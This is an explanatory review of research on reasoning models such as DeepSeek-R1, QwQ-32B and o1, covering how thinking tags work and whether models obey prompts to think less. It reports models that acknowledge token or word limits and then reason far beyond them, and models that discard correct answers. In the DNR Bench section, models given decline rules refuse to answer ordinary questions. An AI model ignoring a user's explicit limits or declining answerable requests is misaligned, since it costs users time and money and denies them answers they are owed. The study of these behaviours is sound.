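# Why reasoning models keep thinking when told to answer directly, and why they discard correct answers

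## How reasoning models start and stop thinking

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is ordinary text in which the model breaks a problem into steps, tries a method, checks the result and sometimes backs up to try another. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek publicly released DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning outside researchers could read and alter. Much of the research on this topic uses R1, smaller related models, or the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

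The extra text improves accuracy on hard problems but takes more time and money on all problems, so users often want to turn the reasoning off or cut it short. Researchers have reported that some models keep reasoning after being prompted to answer immediately, and that some reject a correct solution given to them by a researcher and work the problem again. Interpreting these reports requires knowing how reasoning starts and stops in these models, which is largely a matter of formatting.

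### The tags around the thinking phase

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Chat programs use a chat template to turn the conversation into one long string, with markers for where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins, and the model continues that string.

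Reasoning models add a pair of tags to this format. The thinking phase runs from the opening think tag to the closing think tag, and the text the model writes there is its trace. The answer comes after the closing tag. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models built like R1, similarly defines their output as a reasoning process followed by a final answer.

The opening and closing tags can come from different sources. In Qwen's *Quickstart*, the guide to its Qwen3 models, the model's output contains a whole think block. In the sample code for a newer version, Qwen notes that the thinking text has "no opening tag", which is consistent with a template that has already written that tag into the prompt. With such a template, the model starts in the thinking phase whether or not the question calls for it.

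The closing tag is different, because in normal use the model produces it. It is one token in the vocabulary (number 151668 in Qwen3), and the model predicts it as it predicts any other. *ESTAR* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning early, writes the probability of a whole output $y$, given a prompt $x$, as

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_m \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1}),$$

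where $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the tokens of the output and each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The trace, the closing tag and the answer are all factors in this one product. There is no separate component that rules on whether the model has thought enough.

If the software always takes the most probable token, thinking ends at the first position where that token is the closing tag. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes software that inserts the tag earlier, as soon as its log-probability is close to that of the most probable token. More often, the software draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the closing tag has some chance of being drawn at each position. If that chance were 0.1% at every position, half of all traces would still be running after about 690 tokens. Real probabilities vary by position,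 and some researchers treat them as informative. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) describes a search over candidate traces that discards those in which the model has little confidence in ending its thinking. An instruction to answer directly can shorten the reasoning only by changing which tokens are probable.

The model keeps predicting tokens after the closing tag, and only its training makes those tokens look like an answer instead of more working. Reasoning that restarts after someone other than the model has closed the thinking phase is called renewed thinking, and it is easy to miss. Qwen's sample code looks for the last closing tag in the model's output and labels everything before it as thinking and everything after it as answer. If the output has no closing tag, the code labels all of it as answer. So if an experimenter puts the closing tag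 in the input, the code would label a page of renewed thinking as a long answer with no thinking.

### Reward and imitation

An RL-trained model gets its reasoning from reinforcement learning, that is, from trial and reward. DeepSeek describes the procedure for its first such model, R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It placed each question in a fixed template that told the model to reason first, between think tags, and then to answer. The model wrote 16 outputs per question, and a program scored each output with two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format with the tags. The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group,

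$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and shifts the model's probabilities towards outputs whose advantage $A_i$ is positive. If four of the sixteen outputs are correct and all sixteen have the right format, each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Length appears nowhere in this calculation. A correct output of 300 tokens and a correct output of 30,000 earn the same, provided they fit under the maximum, which was 32,768 tokens for most of the training and 65,536 after that. R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer as training went on. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

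DeepSeek trained the released R1 in more stages, starting with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it trained the model on a mixture of reasoning and other text. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. These stages changed how well the model follows instructions. On IF-Eval, a test of compliance with written instructions, the base model scored 58.6, R1-Zero 46.6 and the finished R1 83.3. IF-Eval does not ask a model to stop reasoning, so these scores don't show whether R1 obeys that request.

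A distilled model learns by imitation. DeepSeek took open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on 800,000 samples that R1 had generated. This training raises the probability of each next token in the sample text. DeepSeek added no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the models were never rewarded for their own correct answers. The 32-billion-parameter version still reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for R1 itself. The distilled models learned where to put the closing tag by copying where R1 had put it. If R1 checked an answer three times before it closed its thinking, the distilled model learned to write three checks. RL-trained and distilled models can therefore produce very similar traces for different reasons, and the results of an experiment on one kind may not apply to the other.

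### Overthinking

The term "overthinking" comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), who defined it in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* as spending excessive computation on simple problems for minimal benefit. In their best-known example, they asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, to add 2 and 3. The model reached the correct answer within 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the problem thirteen times in all and considering binary and Roman numerals along the way. Chen and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of tokens up to the first correct answer by the total, which here gives 39/901, or 4.3%.

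The example is now dated. QwQ-32B-Preview came out in 2024, and DeepSeek reports that R1 tends to use fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1+1. But other reasoning models had the same habit as QwQ. The ones Chen and colleagues tested used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to add 2 and 3, and on grade-school word problems R1 wrote 4.3 solutions per problem, compared with QwQ's 3.1. DeepSeek also acknowledges that R1 overthinks some simple questions. The definition of overthinking is still in use, though later authors have broadened it. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) uses nearly the original definition, thought tokens that bring marginal gains or none. Yue and colleagues also include reasoning that makes the answer less accurate.

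That addition matters because the measure used by Chen and colleagues doesn't distinguish unnecessary reasoning from reasoning that makes the answer worse. It counts a response as successful if at least one solution in it is correct, even if the last one is wrong. A model that reaches the right answer and then abandons it (a right-to-wrong flip) would score the same as a model that reaches the right answer and repeats it for the same number of tokens. From here on, overthinking means both reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer and reasoning that makes the answer worse.

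Most of the experiments use mathematics problems because a program can check the answers, and three tests recur. GSM8K, the easiest, has a test set of 1,319 grade-school word problems that take a short series of elementary calculations. Chen and colleagues note that a middle-school student should be able to solve every one. MATH500 uses problems from high-school competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5, and the level 5 problems resemble those on AIME. AIME has 15 questions with numerical answers. Human participants averaged 6.2 correct answers on the 2025 exam that DeepSeek used for comparison, and R1 averaged 11.3.

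GSM8K is easier than AIME, so the same result can mean different things on the two benchmarks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, R1 scored 96.4% on GSM8K with about 1,056 tokens per problem, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model, scored 92.6% with 220. A model that ignores an instruction to be brief therefore has little to gain from the extra reasoning on GSM8K, but it may have much more to gain on AIME. DeepSeek's conventional model, V3, scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, about half of R1's score.

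### Four ways to cut reasoning short

People can try to make a model reason less in several ways, which act at different points in the token sequence. Papers often discuss these methods together as if they were versions of the same request.

The simplest of the four methods is a suppression prompt, a written instruction in the user's message or in the system message that a developer places before the conversation. Yue and colleagues cite a prompt that tells the model to use at most a given number of tokens. Qwen3 has a short command, /no_think, which a user can type into any message. Qwen calls it a soft switch and states that the model follows the most recent such command in a conversation. With a suppression prompt, the model still produces all of its own output and can comply or fail to comply, so this is the only one of the four methods that is an instruction in the ordinary sense.

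An experimenter can also write the thinking phase for the model. In pre-closed thinking, the input already contains an opening tag, some filler or a ready-made thought, and a closing tag, so the model begins where the answer should come. This makes the reasoning appear finished but doesn't instruct the model not to reason. If the model starts thinking again, more reasoning was a probable continuation of that input. The model may have disregarded the cue, or the sequence may have been rare in its training, especially if the filler is a single sentence and the model's own traces run to thousands of tokens. Qwen's "hard switch" also works through the format. A developer sets it when the template prepares the text, and the user's words stay the same.

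The third way is to supply the answer by putting a correct solution or final result into the prompt or the trace. This removes the need for further work without forbidding it. Continued reasoning is even harder to call disobedience here, because checking a solution is reasonable unless the model has been told it is correct. Experimenters have to count cases where the model only checks a correct solution separately from cases where it checks the solution and then discards it.

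Software can also limit thinking from outside the model. Qwen's guide shows how to set a thinking budget using two calls to the model. The first call generates tokens up to the budget. If no closing tag has appeared by then, the code adds a sentence in the model's voice, saying that the user has limited time and it must give the solution now, followed by the closing tag. The second call lets the model continue from there. Other methods act on single tokens. Yue and colleagues describe one called NOWAIT, which gives words such as "wait" and "hmm" such low scores that the software never selects them. Because software enforces these limits, they are useful for saving money but are poor tests of whether a model follows instructions. Qwen's scheme also stops controlling the output after the closing tag. The model is then in much the same position as with pre-closed thinking, except that it wrote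 the first part of the trace itself, and it could start reasoning again in its answer.

### The claim about suppression

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a January 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, states the strongest version of the idea that reasoning models cannot stop thinking. It describes reasoning as a loop in which a model proposes an approach, develops it and verifies the result. It attributes much of overthinking to the verification step, where models fail to recognise that they already have the correct answer, and adds that "this compulsion persists even when explicitly suppressed". As evidence, it says that models may bypass instructions to answer directly, and that they may discard correct answers someone has provided in order to resume thinking.

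"Compulsion" suggests a single drive to reason that overrides both instructions to answer directly and correct solutions supplied to the model. The two behaviours could also have separate causes. For instance, a model might interpret the instruction as applying only to the style of its final answer, and distrust supplied solutions for an unrelated reason. To support the idea of a single drive, experiments would have to show that models keep reasoning when the instruction is clear, and that they reject solutions they have good grounds to accept.

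The survey gives no rates for either behaviour. It cites three papers from 2025 without indicating which supports which part of the sentence. The studies' designs differ. Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues intervened in the thinking phase, while Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues gave models the correct answer.

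## Experiments that tell the model in words not to think

The simplest way to test whether models keep thinking when told to answer directly is to add a suppression prompt to benchmark questions and count the output tokens. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Manipulation* to get a baseline for their own method, which uses pre-closed thinking. They added the sentence "Let's quickly conclude the answer without showing step-by-step reasoning" to each question they gave QwQ-32B, an RL-trained model from the Qwen team.

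| Benchmark | Tokens without the prompt | Tokens with the prompt | Change | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,791 | 665 | −63% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| MATH500 | 4,537 | 3,190 | −30% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 13,661 | 10,897 | −20% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| LiveBench coding problems | 6,840 | 6,518 | −5% | 66.7% | 63.5% |

On GSM8K, the prompt removed 63% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about two points, so QwQ-32B didn't ignore it. The model must have written less in its thinking phase, because a shorter final answer alone can't explain a saving of 1,126 tokens per problem. That is five times the length of the whole solution that a conventional model wrote for such problems in tests by Chen and colleagues. But QwQ-32B still didn't go straight to the answer, since the remaining 665 tokens are three times what the conventional model used for its full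 solution.

On harder mathematics, the prompt saves a smaller share of tokens, 30% on MATH500 and 20% on AIME, but the absolute saving grows, reaching 2,764 tokens per AIME problem. At least some of the missing reasoning was useful, because QwQ-32B lost more than a third of its correct answers on AIME. AIME is a small benchmark, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a model that ignored the prompt should have scored about 70%.

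The instruction only forbids showing the steps, so a model could comply by reasoning at length between the think tags and then printing only the answer. Liu and colleagues report one count for all the generated text, so their figures don't show how much of each reduction came from the trace. They also ran a compressed version of QwQ-32B to save memory, and the uncompressed model may respond somewhat differently.

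In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) told several Qwen3 models not to overthink and measured the effect separately on easy and hard questions. The easy set has 1,460 questions, such as how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. Most are general questions that the researchers kept only if a conventional model, Llama-4-Maverick, answered them correctly all eight times. The hard set has 550 puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, and 60 problems from mathematics competitions. Averaged across the models, thinking on the easy questions fell by 23%, from 1,493 tokens to 1,147, and accuracy stayed at 96.7%. On the hard questions, output fell by 6%, from 13,207 tokens to 12,424, and accuracy went from 43.1% to 42.0%.

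"Don't overthink" is a milder request than "don't think", and a model can follow it while using thousands of tokens on a maze. Using 1,147 tokens on a question about the length of a steel rod is harder to justify. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran Qwen3 models with thinking switched off in the chat template, and the models still got 94.5% of the easy questions right with no thinking tokens. The models can therefore answer such questions directly, but a written request is a weak way to make them do so. Asking for more thinking also had little effect. When the models were told to think step by step, their thinking on the easy questions rose by about 10% and their accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

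### Limits in tokens and seconds

A numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation than a request to be quick. *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) tested two such limits on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1: "Use no more than 100 tokens in thinking" and "Think for only 10 seconds." The questions came from two tasks, with 100 from each. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and in the last-letter task, it has to join the last letters of the words in a list of names.

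The table below gives the average number of reasoning tokens per question, with accuracy in brackets. For the last two columns, Srivastava and colleagues set no limit but put several questions in the same prompt.

| Model and task | One question, no limit | 100-token limit | 10-second limit | Five questions together | Fifteen questions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, Game of 24 | 2,301 (97%) | 1,256 (85%) | 1,424 (96%) | 586 (97%) | 171 (95%) |
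| R1, last letters | 1,768 (96%) | 852 (92%) | 974 (94%) | 426 (98%) | 138 (100%) |
| o1, Game of 24 | 2,361 (96%) | 1,952 (45%) | 2,125 (89%) | 638 (97%) | 246 (96%) |
| o1, last letters | 1,789 (95%) | 1,607 (77%) | 1,680 (92%) | 499 (97%) | 171 (96%) |

Neither model came close to the 100-token limit. R1 cut its reasoning by about half and o1 by 10% to 17%, which left o1 at nearly twenty times the limit on the Game of 24. Language models can't reliably count their own tokens, but miscounting is unlikely to explain an overshoot of 750 to 1,850 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues report that models often acknowledged the limit and then reasoned at length anyway. This observation presumably comes from R1, because OpenAI discloses how many reasoning tokens o1 uses but not the text.

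Oddly, o1's accuracy on the Game of 24 fell from 96% to 45% when it cut its reasoning by only 17%. Srivastava and colleagues don't explain this. The 17% is an average, so o1 may have given up early on some puzzles and worked as long as ever on others. They also marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't parse it, so part of the loss could be due to formatting. Either way, the prompt had a large effect on o1, nearly all of it harmful. Someone who looked only at the token count would have concluded that o1 had mostly ignored the limit.

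The wording around the limits may have weakened them. In the same template, Srivastava and colleagues also asked the model to begin its explanation of each answer with "Let's think step by step". A model given the 100-token limit was therefore also asked to write out its working, though in the answer and not in the thinking phase.

### Several questions in one prompt

Batch prompting, which puts several questions in one prompt, began as a way to save money, because the user sends the shared instructions only once. In the tests by Srivastava and colleagues, it shortened the reasoning far more than either limit did. With fifteen Game of 24 puzzles in one prompt, R1 used 171 reasoning tokens per puzzle, a cut of 93%, and still solved 95% of them. Across 13 benchmarks and both models, the average fell from 2,950 tokens per question to 710, while accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

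On two tasks, R1 produced a reasoning trace of roughly the same length however many questions the prompt contained. It wrote about 2,300 tokens for a single Game of 24 puzzle and about 2,570 for fifteen, or 171 per puzzle. On the last-letter task, it wrote about 1,770 tokens for one question and 2,060 for fifteen. The average total across all 13 benchmarks grew more, from 2,950 tokens to about 10,650, but this is still less than four times the reasoning for fifteen times the questions.

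Srivastava and colleagues offer three conjectures about the cause. Having to fit many answers into one response may push the model to be brief with each. A short first answer may also set a pattern for the rest, or the presence of other questions may be a cue that none of them needs exhaustive treatment. Their experiments can't separate these, since every batch contained questions from a single benchmark. Such batches also let the model work out a method once and reuse it, which saves tokens for a reason unrelated to overthinking. The researchers also prompted the model in words to be efficient, using a template that includes a reminder of how many questions it has to solve and a request to plan ahead so as to answer "cheaply and efficiently".

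Some of the saving came from less second-guessing. R1 wrote "wait" 21 times when it solved five Game of 24 puzzles separately and once when it solved the same five together. On one last-letter question that included the name José, R1 found the correct string within a few hundred tokens. It then wrote more than 5,000 more about whether the accent and the capital letters mattered, until the connection timed out with no answer. R1 answered the same question correctly when it was part of a batch. Srivastava and colleagues count a time-out as a wrong answer, which partly explains why accuracy rose when the reasoning got shorter.

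The averages over 13 benchmarks may be unreliable. The results list R1 at only 42% on competition mathematics but 80% on BBEH, a set of very hard general reasoning tasks, and o1 at 88% and 42%. Two swapped columns would explain this. The figures for the Game of 24 and the last-letter task look sound, and they are enough to show that R1 and o1 can solve these problems with about a tenth of their usual reasoning. On the last-letter task, R1 made no errors in batches of fifteen and averaged 138 tokens per question. That is close to the 100-token limit it had exceeded eightfold when the limit was set in a prompt. So R1 could write much less about each question and still answer correctly.

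### Instructions about the trace itself

These prompts all ask for less reasoning. Their modest effect could mean that length is especially hard to control, or that instructions of any kind have little influence on the thinking phase. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, built a benchmark that helps to tell these apart. It pairs 300 questions in mathematics and science, from GSM8K and AIME among other sources, with six kinds of instruction about how the model should write its trace:

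- reason only in a named language, such as Chinese or Hindi
- keep to a word limit, for example "When reasoning, respond with less than 80 words"
- end the reasoning with a fixed disclaimer, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI"
- put the reasoning in JSON, a format for structured data
- write only in capital letters
- use no commas

Software checks whether each trace complies. Kwon and colleagues tested six open models, including R1, one of its distilled models and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. On average, 15.6% of traces complied. The best model, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, reached about 25%. Kwon and colleagues also asked the same models to write out their reasoning in the answer and apply the same rules there. Compliance then averaged 57.3%, and the Qwen3 model reached 78.7%. The models evidently understood the rules and could often follow them, but they followed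 them much less often in the thinking phase.

In one of their examples, they prompted R1 to add 10 and 5 and to reason in fewer than five words. The trace began with a statement that the user wanted the reasoning to stay under five words, which itself broke the limit, and R1 then gave the correct answer. This matches what Srivastava and colleagues saw with the 100-token limit, where the trace also mentioned the instruction but continued regardless.

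Results differed sharply by type of instruction. In the thinking phase, no model complied with requests for JSON or capital letters, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its answers. Every model scored above 27% on the choice of language, but a model that always reasons in English would score 27% without following any instructions, because the benchmark asks for English in 14 of its 52 language items. R1 scored 100% on language, so instructions can control at least some features of the text it writes in its thinking phase.

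Models may score low because they take "when reasoning" to refer to the explanation in their answer. Kwon and colleagues tested this on three models by adding an instruction that the reasoning must go between the think tags. The scores barely changed, so confusion about which text the user means is unlikely to be the main problem for these rules. It could still be the main problem for Liu and colleagues' prompt, which doesn't mention the thinking phase and specifies only what the model should show.

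Of the instructions Kwon and colleagues tested, the word limit is the closest to a suppression prompt. They set it at the length that the shortest fifth of traces stay under when there is no instruction. A model that ignores the limit should therefore comply about 20% of the time, and only a higher score is evidence of obedience. But the finished benchmark takes its limits from GPT-OSS-120B, which usually writes the shortest traces of the six models, so the limit is tighter for the other five. Because the scoring is pass-or-fail, one of them could shorten its trace considerably and still get no credit. QwQ-32B's 63% cut on GSM8K could count as a failure under this scoring, which is one reason studies that count tokens report less bleak results than studies that score obedience.

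When a trace broke its instruction, Kwon and colleagues showed the model the trace, pointed out the failure and asked the question again. Compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points on average and by 23.7 for R1, although no model reached 45%. Compliance with the word limit improved especially, but Kwon and colleagues warn against reading too much into that, because on the second attempt a model often reasons about the conversation so far instead of working the problem from scratch, and this alone makes its trace shorter.

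Compliance also fell as the questions got harder. Kwon and colleagues compared each model's accuracy and compliance across the five sources of questions. The two were positively correlated in all six models, with an average correlation of 0.78, though each correlation rests on five points, so the exact values mean little. Hard questions also produce long traces, which give a model more opportunities to slip, for instance by using a comma. Length accounts for much of the effect in only some models. Adjusting for it lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.34 for the large Qwen3 model and from 0.39 to 0.10 for R1, but hardly changed it for the distilled model or either GPT-OSS model.

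Harder problems also seem to reduce compliance in the answer. For the Qwen3 model, compliance was 69.8 points higher in the answer than in the trace on GSM8K, but only 26.2 points higher on AIME. Compliance in the traces was already low, so most of that narrowing must come from lower compliance in the answers. Part of the poor compliance on hard problems may therefore reflect a general decline in instruction-following on demanding tasks, rather than a specific difficulty with thinking less.

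Kwon and colleagues then tried to repair the problem by finetuning GPT-OSS-20B. They rewrote the model's own traces to obey their instructions and trained the model to imitate them. After 238 examples, overall compliance rose from 11% to 27%. Compliance rose from zero to 35% for capital letters, 14% for the disclaimer and 9% for JSON, but it fell for the word limit. After another 715 examples, compliance with the word limit reached 38%, above where it had started, and overall compliance reached 44%. However, accuracy fell from 77% to 68%, which Kwon and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The training data may partly explain the slow progress on length, since only 72% of the rewritten traces for the word limit kept to it, compared with at least 93% for every other instruction.

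### Telling the model when it may stop

None of these instructions told the model what would count as an acceptable short answer, but those tested in *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) did. The benchmark, whose name stands for "Don't Reason", consists of 150 prompts for which the right response is brief. Some refer to documents that don't exist. Others contain sums that don't add up, include a lot of unnecessary detail, or lack the information needed to answer. Bamgbose and colleagues first gave each prompt alone and then with instructions on the expected behaviour, such as declining when a question has no answer. The paper doesn't include the wording of these instructions. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses and agreed with human labels about 85% of the time.

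With the instructions, R1's score within 1,000 tokens rose from 0% to 100% on the nonexistent documents and from 0% to 76% on both the faulty sums and the needlessly complicated questions, but only from 0% to 20% on the unanswerable ones. Only correct answers finished within that limit counted, so these gains mean that R1 also stopped much sooner. In one case, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters noticed early that the quantities in a recipe were inconsistent, yet wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to reconcile them. With instructions, it answered correctly in 2,760 tokens. Depending on the category, average token use was up to 70 times that of GPT-4o, a conventional model, without instructions and between 2 and 20 times with them.

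Bamgbose and colleagues attribute most of the gain in accuracy to the instruction to decline. This suggests that models may overthink some unanswerable questions because nothing in the prompt makes "this can't be answered" an acceptable reply. That explanation doesn't apply to adding 2 and 3, which has an acceptable answer. It doesn't cover every model either. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, still scored no more than 12% in any category within the 1,000-token cap, although the instructions greatly reduced its total output and it did well without the cap. The paper appeared in 2026, but its models, like the others discussed here, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may comply at different rates.

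One group of 25 prompts tests whether a model sticks to what the prompt asks, and the judge accepts a reply only if it does. A typical prompt describes a friend's work on gravitational lensing at length and then briefly asks how things are going. R1 scored 4% on these prompts with or without the instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, dropped from 80% to 4% when it received the instructions, and GPT-4o dropped from 84% to 8%. In the responses that Bamgbose and colleagues examined, both models applied the rules about unanswerable or missing questions to a prompt that contained an ordinary question, and didn't answer it.

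## Experiments that close the thinking phase in advance

Several studies of pre-closed thinking borrowed their template from *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025). The template has a single sentence between the thinking tags: "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

Ma and colleagues tested the template on distilled models, mainly the 32-billion-parameter one based on Qwen. On one AIME problem about logarithms, this model wrote 6,099 tokens with normal thinking and 373 with the template, and it reached the correct answer, 25, both times. In the short response, the model still showed its working, applying a rule for logarithms to each of two equations and combining them line by line. It left out the exploration in its normal trace, where it had found 25 early, expressed doubt about it and tried a long numerical search before returning to 25. So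 "no thinking" in this experiment means that the model skips the thinking phase but can still reason in its answer.

The pre-closed condition changed the user's message as well as the template. In the examples that Ma and colleagues provide, the message normally asks the model to think carefully and reason step by step. In the pre-closed condition, the message for the AIME problem ends with "Please write the answer for this math problem directly without any thinking process". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of this suppression prompt from the effect of closing the thinking phase.

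Ma and colleagues used seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving, and report that the model needed 2 to 5.1 times fewer tokens with the template. On the two theorem-proving benchmarks, it did as well as with normal thinking. On the other five, it did worse on a single attempt but caught up when it had many attempts. The measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If $n$ responses to a problem include $c$ correct ones, then

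$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all problems. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts scores 5% at $k=1$ and about 96% at $k=64$. Catching up at high $k$ shows that the model can find the answer without a thinking phase, but a user who asks only once would still do better with one.

The paper's best-known comparison uses the same token limit for both conditions. With about 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, a contest easier than AIME, the model scored 51.3% with the template and 28.9% with normal thinking. Normal thinking is at its weakest at that limit, because the software often has to cut off the trace and force an answer. With around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking was ahead again on single attempts.

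*AdaptThink* (2025) leaves the sentence out of the template and forces the model's first output token to be the closing tag. On simple problems, this worked as well as normal thinking or better, and the responses were much shorter.

### How QwQ-32B responded to the template

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, tested the same sentence on QwQ-32B, the RL-trained model, using the whole GSM8K test set and all of MATH500. The model often started thinking again. The user's message contains only the question and a rule about format: "Your final answer should follow immediately after the phrase 'The final answer is'." Nothing in the template asks the model to skip its thinking.

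Zhu and colleagues checked the outputs by hand and sorted them into three groups:

- **Direct answer.** One question asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. QwQ-32B wrote only that the final answer is 540.
- **Explicit renewed thinking.** Another asks how long a choir will sing if it performs a 150-second song twice and a 240-second song once. QwQ-32B added up the times, wrote a new closing tag and then gave its answer.
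- **Implicit renewed thinking.** Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days, and five don't grow. QwQ-32B multiplied to get 30, wrote "But wait", subtracted five and answered 25, without ever writing a closing tag.

Without its closing tag, the choir example would look like an ordinary worked solution. Implicit renewed thinking has no such tag, so annotators have to use their judgement to label it. Most cases on GSM8K were probably clear, though, because responses with renewed thinking averaged more than 3,500 tokens.

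The table shows how QwQ-32B did in each group, and how it did on the same questions when it thought normally.

| Benchmark and response | Questions | Accuracy, pre-closed | Tokens, pre-closed | Accuracy, normal | Tokens, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answer | 948 | 37.76% | 35 | 94.09% | 5,049 |
| GSM8K, explicit | 296 | 96.35% | 3,505 | 95.61% | 5,197 |
| GSM8K, implicit | 75 | 92.00% | 4,037 | 94.67% | 7,583 |
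| MATH500, direct answer | 118 | 52.54% | 29 | 99.15% | 5,714 |
| MATH500, explicit | 379 | 97.63% | 9,296 | 95.78% | 10,788 |
| MATH500, implicit | 3 | 100% | 710 | 100% | 3,965 |

QwQ-32B answered 72% of the GSM8K questions directly, but only 24% of the MATH500 questions. On GSM8K, only 38% of its direct answers were right. Those questions weren't unusually hard, since the model got 94% of them right with normal thinking. By the group figures, about 590 of its 607 errors on GSM8K were direct answers. When it started thinking again, it was about as accurate as usual and used fewer tokens, a third fewer in the explicit group on GSM8K.

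Many of the wrong answers were close. On a question about mixing two drinks, the model answered 16 litres instead of 15, and for a point on a curve it gave (15, −23) instead of (15, −29). Zhu and colleagues infer that the model does part of the calculation without writing it down.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest that QwQ-32B resumed thinking on the questions it found more complex. The MATH500 results fit this explanation. When allowed to think normally, the model used nearly twice as many tokens on the questions where it had resumed thinking as on those it had answered directly. On GSM8K, the difference was only 3%. The model also gave hundreds of wrong direct answers to questions it could solve by thinking, which suggests that it did not judge well when it needed to think. Zhu and colleagues did find that the model's confidence and internal attention differed between the two groups of questions.

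### Outlines written by other models

Liu and colleagues put useful content between the tags instead of a sentence announcing that the thinking was over. They took 100 problems each from GSM8K and MATH500 and had four conventional Qwen models list the key points for solving each one, without calculations or a final answer. Then they placed each outline in the thinking phase and counted the closing tags in the response. The table gives the counts for QwQ-32B.

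| Model that wrote the outline | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89 | 171 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | 112 |
| Qwen-Plus | 38 | 94 |
| Qwen-Max | 44 | 89 |

A sample of 100 problems produced 171 closing tags, so some responses must have contained more than one, and these counts don't give the percentage of problems on which QwQ-32B resumed thinking. Outlines from the two strongest models still led to about half as many tags as outlines from the weakest. With outlines from the 7B model, the MATH500 problems on which QwQ-32B resumed thinking were also harder, with an average level of 3.58 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for the rest.

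The outlines were deliberately incomplete. In one example, the question is how many red blocks are in a tower, and the outline has two steps: note that there are 4 blue blocks, then "determine the number". QwQ-32B started from the beginning, as a person with only those notes would have had to, and found the correct answer, 20.

Of the two distilled models that Liu and colleagues tested, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote at most 3 closing tags per 100 problems and the 32-billion-parameter model wrote none. Liu and colleagues conclude that RL-trained models keep thinking until they judge that they have reasoned enough, while distilled models stop at the closing tag because they have learned that pattern.

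Other tests in the same paper weaken this conclusion. In their standard layout, Liu and colleagues put the end-of-turn marker before the thinking phase, although it normally comes at the end of the answer. When they put it after the thinking phase, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote 85 to 88 closing tags on GSM8K and 155 to 172 on MATH500, nearly as many as QwQ-32B. The 32-billion-parameter model still wrote very few, but it also wrote very few when they removed the think tags, including the closing one, from around the outline. Its low counts are therefore poor evidence that a closing tag stops it from thinking.

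### Two different results on GSM8K

Liu and colleagues also tested an empty thinking phase. The table compares it with normal thinking for QwQ-32B and the larger distilled model.

| Model and benchmark | Tokens, normal | Tokens, empty phase | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, empty phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 1,791 | 1,552 | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 4,537 | 4,321 | 88.5% | 80.4% |
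| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 13,661 | 12,085 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Distilled 32B, GSM8K | 439 | 223 | 88.3% | 89.7% |
| Distilled 32B, MATH500 | 2,973 | 609 | 84.0% | 69.4% |
| Distilled 32B, AIME 2024 | 9,915 | 9,032 | 68.9% | 43.3% |

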